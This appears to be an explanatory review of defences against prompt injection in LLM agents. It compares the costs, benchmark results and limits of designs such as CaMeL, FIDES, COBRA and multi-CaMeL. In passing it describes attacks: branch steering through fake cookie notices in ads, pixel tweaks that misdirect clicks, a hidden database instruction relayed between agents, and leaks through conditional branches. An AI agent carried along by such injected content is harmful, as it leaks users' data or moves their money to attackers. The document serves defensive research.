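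Tracking secrets correctly through a program's conditions is hard. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program in which a public variable called `rich` starts out true and becomes false only in a branch that depends on the user's bank balance. If the balance is high, the program skips that branch, so CaMeL never marks `rich` as secret, and a later step can email the attacker whenever `rich` is true. An attacker can't write this program, so the leak requires a plan that happens to be written this way. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL reruns a failed program in a loop its labels don't cover, and each rerun can leak one more bit. FIDES deliberately doesn't track secrets through conditions that depend on data, which they call defensible but hard to audit.

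One proposed defense is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. A machine-checked proof covers every program written in the language, including programs that a model generates, but the guarantee still depends on which values a program explicitly marks as trusted. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an agent built this way succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The agent was about as useful as CaMeL without policy checks, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's utility.

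### Outside the proofs

Dongol's proofs cover leaks, but not injections that make an agent delete files or pay a thief without revealing anything, which for many users are the greater danger. They also don't cover agents that choose each action after seeing the result of the last, as most ordinary agents do, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent for comparison. The proofs assume that the planner is trustworthy and that tools' replies don't depend on what the agent asks them, so they don't apply when the agent uses a search engine that the attacker runs.

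The definition of relative security can be lenient. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone who guesses a secret whether the guess was right. An injection that sends the whole secret then counts as relatively secure, because the right guess could already distinguish any two secrets, even though each guess reveals very little. Dongol offers a stricter version that rejects this case, and the fence theorem satisfies it.

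### Branch steering

The agent that sends a 1 or a 0 leaks information through its choice of branch. The same weakness can cause harm without a leak, in an attack that Foerster and colleagues named "branch steering". The attacker arranges for the agent to observe something false, which sends it down a branch that its plan already contains. The attacker does not need to give the agent any instructions.

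One demonstration of this attack targeted agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents' plans almost always include a branch for closing cookie notices, so the attack placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reported a notice, the branch ran, and the agent's click took it to the attacker's site. In another version, tiny changes to an advertisement's pixels made the model return the wrong place to click.

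Cross-checking did not reliably help. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped the fake notice in one advertising format but failed in another, where the attacker controlled more of that code. The altered pixels also fooled a second model that checked the first, even when it was set to be so suspicious that it raised many false alarms. Policies like those used for email tools are also hard to apply here, because a command to click a point on the screen doesn't show whether the click will close a notice or confirm a payment.

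Control-flow integrity still limits the damage, because an attacker has to predict the plan well enough to misuse an action in it. Cookie notices are an easy target because nearly every plan handles them the same way. An attacker who wanted to steer a bank transfer would have to supply several false observations that fit one particular plan.

### STEER-Bench and COBRA

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a benchmark for these attacks with 101 tasks, from making bank transfers to adjusting drug doses. They also built a defence called COBRA. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent, 89.5% against a plain dual LLM agent and 0% against COBRA. On tasks without an attack, COBRA kept 97% of the dual LLM agent's utility.

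COBRA's planner writes a branching program in advance, as CaMeL's does, and attaches limits to each branch, such as which sites the agent may contact, which tools it may call and which values it may send. If the task needs a critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, COBRA asks the user before it starts. While the program runs, the quarantined model reports what is on the screen in a fixed format, such as a price as a number, and ordinary code chooses the branch. A nested branch adds its own limits to those of the branches around it, and a branch's permissions end when the agent leaves it.

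COBRA checks the web requests and tool calls that leave the computer, rather than clicks, because the same click can have different effects. If a branch permits a payment of $40, COBRA blocks a request to pay $80 no matter which button produced it.

To set limits this fine, the planner needs an approved description of what each site lets a visitor do, and websites rarely publish one. Without it, COBRA falls back on a list of allowed sites. On WASP, an existing benchmark of web attacks, COBRA with only this list blocked the five attacks that contacted another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on. In one of those 14, the user wanted to comment on an issue on the code-hosting site GitLab, and the injection tried to install an access key there instead. With approved descriptions, COBRA blocked all 19. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of text that the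 agent was allowed to post, which such limits cannot check.

The headline rates for the other two agents come from the 74 attack cases that they could run, while COBRA's comes from all 199. The standard agent ran on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, so its 94.4% rate is weak evidence of how the best current models would do. The dual LLM agent had no policy checks. The team that designed COBRA also designed the benchmark and built each group of attacks around one of COBRA's components. An attack counted as successful when a harmful action broke the limits in force at that point. Switching off the relevant component let through between 55% and 100% of the attacks in each group. This is good evidence that the components work as intended, but weaker evidence about attacks that the designers did not think of.

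Tests on four outside benchmarks partly answer this concern. COBRA's authors considered 1,259 of the 1,312 attacks within its scope, and it blocked all of them. But 1,210 of those came from a single benchmark, in which a malicious tool description leads an agent to call the wrong tool or pass it the wrong values. In another 13 cases from that benchmark, the harmful call was identical to the legitimate one and the damage happened on the attacker's server, where COBRA can't detect it.

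COBRA's checks also miss anything that takes another route, such as a desktop program's direct writes to the disk. They can even fail on an ordinary purchase if the shop's checkout request lists the items but not the total. COBRA then has to read the price from the screen, where it may not be able to tell the shop's price from a number in an advertisement.

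## How much usefulness do the patterns cost?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine five designs for an assistant that finds and sorts files on a computer. A user might ask it to move every tax-related PDF into a folder called Taxes, or to identify the songs in a music folder through an online service and rename each file with its artist and title. The attacker controls the name and contents of at least one file and wants the assistant to run a harmful command or send data out.

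The first design gives the model a shell, a text interface that can run any command on the machine. The assistant can then do both jobs in principle. It can also delete many files by mistake, even without an attacker, and any file it reads may contain instructions that lead it to run an attacker's code. In the second design, the user approves each command before it runs. The assistant keeps its full range of abilities but loses much of its convenience, because the user has to judge a stream of commands. Approval adds little security, since few non-experts understand the commands and an attacker can make a harmful one look innocent.

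With the third design, a fixed menu of commands, the assistant is safe from anything in the files but can't pick out the ones about tax. Plan-then-execute, the fourth, restores some flexibility because the model may choose any commands, as long as it chooses them before it reads anything. For the tax request, it might commit to `find`, which searches for files, and `mv`, which moves them. But an injection can make the assistant use those same commands to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, without adding a step to the plan. The same pattern protected the email assistant much better because its plan fixed the recipient, so an attacker could change only the wording of one message. A fixed plan therefore gives less protection when its tools are more general.

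The fifth design combines the dual LLM and map-reduce patterns, so the main model gets only a yes or no, or a category from a list, for each file. At worst, a malicious file is moved to the wrong place. This is the most useful of the designs that offer real protection, so more security doesn't always mean less usefulness. But it works only for jobs that can be split by file and need narrow answers. The tax request fits easily, while renaming songs fits less well because an artist's name isn't a yes-or-no answer or a category from a list, and the assistant would have to put text from the music service into the file name without seeing it.

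Questions about a database are harder to divide. An unprotected agent asked whether product A or product B has the better sales outlook can query the database, read the results, and use them to keep revising its queries and analysis. The protected agent never reads the data, so the user has to notice if a chart doesn't answer the question. The agent was appealing because people who can't write queries could use it, but those people are likely to struggle to work out what went wrong.

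A programming agent loses more usefulness, because in the safest design it sees outside code only as a formal description of the available functions, without the explanations and worked examples that programmers usually learn a new library from. Letting the agent read everything and asking the user to approve sensitive actions is a poor substitute, because a hijacked agent can add a line to the program that requires a malicious package, then wait for the user to install the package when the program fails to compile.

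### Operating a computer

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe these losses qualitatively. Foerster and colleagues measured the loss for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such agents need especially long plans. They reported that an agent with CaMeL's design retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary software such as Chrome and LibreOffice.

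That figure covers only tasks that the unprotected model had already solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, unprotected and with one attempt of at most 15 steps, solved 109 of the 339 tasks that software can score automatically. Given five attempts at each of those 109 tasks, the protected agent solved 62 (57%) at least once. With one attempt at each, as the unprotected model had, it solved 31 (28%).

For most users, 28% is the more relevant figure. Counting the best of five attempts assumes that something can pick out the successful one, and on a real computer, later attempts can't undo mistakes such as sending the wrong email. However, 28% probably exaggerates the loss a little, because the comparison gives the unprotected model a perfect score on tasks it solved once, and it would presumably fail some of them on a second run. The 15-step limit held Claude's overall score to 37.7%, compared with a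 published 58.1% at 50 steps, so the 109 tasks leave out many longer ones that may be harder to plan without looking.

Foerster and colleagues also report that the design improved small open models' performance by up to 19%, but the protected models had three attempts and the unprotected models had one. With one attempt each, the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 60 of the 339 tasks unprotected and 51 protected. The loss is probably small because the protected agent uses a much stronger model as its planner. On those 60 tasks, the team tried three models for reading the screen, and with five attempts their results were within about three percentage points of one another.

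The agent's success depended heavily on the instructions given to the planner. With a generic prompt, the protected agent solved 11 of the 60 tasks in three attempts. It solved 35 when the prompt told the planner to write programs that check what is on the screen before each action. These instructions don't weaken security, because the planner still never sees untrusted data, but they took the team about as much engineering effort as others have put into entire computer-use agents. Results also varied by application. With Claude reading the screen and five attempts per task, the agent solved 11 of 12 tasks in the code editor VS Code, but only 4 of 13 in LibreOffice's spreadsheet and none of 4 in the media player VLC.

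The protection also requires more computation. On a subset of 17 tasks, CaMeL's design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and FIDES's design used 29.6 times as many. FIDES uses more because it sends its planner the whole history at every step. The paid models cost $5.40 in total for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES, yet FIDES solved only one more of the 60 UI-TARS tasks in five attempts (40, compared with 39 for CaMeL).

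This difference matters for products because Microsoft chose FIDES for the experimental protection in its Agent Framework. The extra loss of usefulness is probably smaller there than on OSWorld, since an agent that calls well-defined tools needs fewer steps than one that clicks through screens.

### Tasks that need a new plan

In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a March 2026 position paper written mostly at NVIDIA, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues argue that a general agent can't work from a fixed plan. They think it has to revise both its plan and its security policies as it goes. Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend, and the service replies that the company has replaced the address in the plan. An agent with a fixed plan could only repeat the failed request, whereas a useful agent would read the new documentation, switch to the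 new address, and adjust its code to the new format.

A planner could foresee that failure and write a branch for it. Debugging is harder to plan for. An agent that runs a program's tests and fixes whatever fails can't know its next step until it reads the failure report, which might show a simple counting error or a fault that requires restructuring the program. Each fix then changes what fails next. Xiang and colleagues argue that nobody can list all these possibilities beforehand, and that every added branch gives an attacker another path to steer the agent into.

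Fixed security policies cause similar problems. CaMeL's policy for AgentDojo's `send_money` tool allows a payment only if the recipient comes from the user's request and is permitted to see all the transfer details. This blocks a legitimate request like "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com", because the account to pay appears only in the bill. The policy also doesn't restrict where the amount comes from. If the user asks the agent to "Pay Joe back for the bouquet of flowers he bought at Store XYZ", the agent has to look up the price, and a malicious web page can inflate it.

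A better rule could narrow the gap in the second example, for instance by requiring the user to confirm any amount found online. The first is harder to fix. If the policy let a bill name its own recipient, an attacker who tampered with the bill could redirect the payment. The rule blocks honest and forged bills for the same reason, and telling them apart requires knowledge of the supplier that a general payment rule doesn't contain.

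Designs without replanning have still scored well, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to how rarely the tests require it. According to a count they credit to AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. An agent that failed all six could still score 94%. Existing benchmarks mostly use tasks of three or four steps in which nothing goes wrong.

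The attacks in these benchmarks are also too easy to stop. Their wording is fixed, and they usually try to trigger an action very different from the one the user wanted, such as posting misinformation when the user asked for a summary. A real attacker might change a transfer from $100 to $1,000. AgentDojo can therefore make a rigid design look more useful and more secure than it would be in practice.

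### Letting a model judge the changes

Xiang and colleagues would let the agent replan, but only with a second model's approval. When the billing service retires its address, the planning model proposes using the new address and updating the code that reads the reply. The second model decides whether the user's task justifies that change. It receives the proposal and a structured record of what the agent has done, but not the web page or error message that prompted the proposal. This gives an attacker much less opportunity to put text directly in front of the second model, and developers can train that model for one narrow decision instead of making it resist every possible text.

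They suggest two other ways to use models under similar limits. In one, the agent repeats each instruction it is about to follow, and ordinary software traces the words to their source. The system can then block any instruction that came from outside or ask the user about it. In the other, a model writes a check for a particular piece of data. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the check might accept only a number from the right cell of the results table and ignore the surrounding prose.

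Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a model's judgement rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make crude attacks fail and sophisticated ones difficult, and they point out that human assistants also fall for phishing emails but are still worth employing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also doubt that a general agent can have a guarantee, but they give up generality, whereas Xiang and colleagues keep it and accept some risk.

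No experiments have tested the proposal. Hiding text from the judge makes the judge harder to deceive but also gives it less evidence. A malicious package with a plausible name looks much like a genuine one in a structured proposal, and the hidden text may contain what would distinguish them. Xiang and colleagues accept that such cases may need a person's decision or a company rule, which brings back some of the interruptions that agents are supposed to remove.

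Foerster and colleagues offer a partial answer to the case for replanning, though they don't address that paper directly. They found that many computer tasks depend less on live data than they seem to. Cookie notices, closed browsers and failed clicks come up in almost every task that uses a web browser, so a developer can teach the planner once how to prepare for them. Training on the kinds of task an agent will face could make more of its work predictable. The researchers also expect the gap to narrow as planners improve, without any change to the security design.

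Foerster and colleagues' comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks gives this some support. With five attempts, GPT-5 solved 12 tasks and the two weakest planners solved 4 each. But GPT-5 solved only 3 on its first attempt, fewer than Grok-4's 5, so its lead came from producing varied plans and having several chances. The researchers also concede that some navigation is very hard to plan without seeing the site first. In one task, the agent starts on drugs.com and has to find a list of natural products, which is under a category of a page that the search results don't clearly identify. Their answer works best for problems that recur from task to task, and doesn't help much with debugging, where the next step depends on the contents of an error report.

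### CaMeL for several agents

An October 2026 extension of CaMeL by Peters-Gill and colleagues is a stronger test of whether better models close the gap. They studied systems in which one agent delegates parts of a task to others, and found that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. In their demonstration, a user asks the main agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The main agent gets the data from a database agent, summarises it, and asks a notification agent to send the summary. An attacker has hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. CaMeL keeps that text away from the main and database agents' planners. But the main agent then pastes the summary, which contains the instruction, into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats the whole request as coming from its user and adds the email to its plan.

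Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which the planner can refer to by name but not read. The interpreter blocks a request if its instruction depends on anything a tool returned. The team tested five models on a version of AgentDojo with the tools divided among several agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The guarantee applies when each agent takes requests from only one other agent, and it assumes that the interpreter tracks data correctly, which CaMeL's interpreter doesn't always do.

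The team measured the loss of usefulness on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment. Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest. Stronger models seem to lose less, as Foerster and colleagues predicted, but a loss of more than 13 points is still substantial.

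The causes of failure also support Xiang and colleagues' view. Most of the failures happened because the agent had settled its plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step when the data showed that one was needed. In several others, an agent couldn't find the records for the requested machine or dates and returned some for a similar machine or period. The main agent had written its program before that reply arrived, so the program used the records as if they were the right ones.

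### Adding controls to an existing agent

Rebuilding an agent around a fixed plan is a lot of work, so a developer might prefer to add a security check to an existing agent. In October, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *INFUSE* on agents that work through a shell, with the same broad powers as the first file assistant. They adapted two checks. The first, Progent, compares each command with a list of what the task requires. The second uses CaMeL's idea of setting the rules from the user's request alone, and blocks commands that break them. Each of five models was tested on 200 combinations of task and attack under each condition.

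| Model | Attack success: no check | CaMeL-style | Progent | Tasks completed: no check | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
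| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

In this form, neither check clearly reduced the attack success rate for any model, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose with Progent. Progent also reduced usefulness by around two-thirds or more for three of the four models with utility figures.

Nguyen and colleagues limit this conclusion to their own shell versions of Progent and CaMeL. The limit matters because they didn't build CaMeL's interpreter or its quarantined model. The model that chose the commands still read the untrusted files, so their version of CaMeL lacked the separation that the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns depend on.

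The test may also have understated what the checks achieved. None of the 20 attacks tried to steal data, which is a large part of what CaMeL's rules are meant to prevent. Many attempted small changes to local files, such as lowering a version number, that are hard to distinguish from ordinary programming work. The model that scored the results was also told to count an agent as compromised once it adopted the attacker's goal, even if it achieved nothing. A check that blocked a harmful command after the agent tried to run it could therefore still count as a failure.
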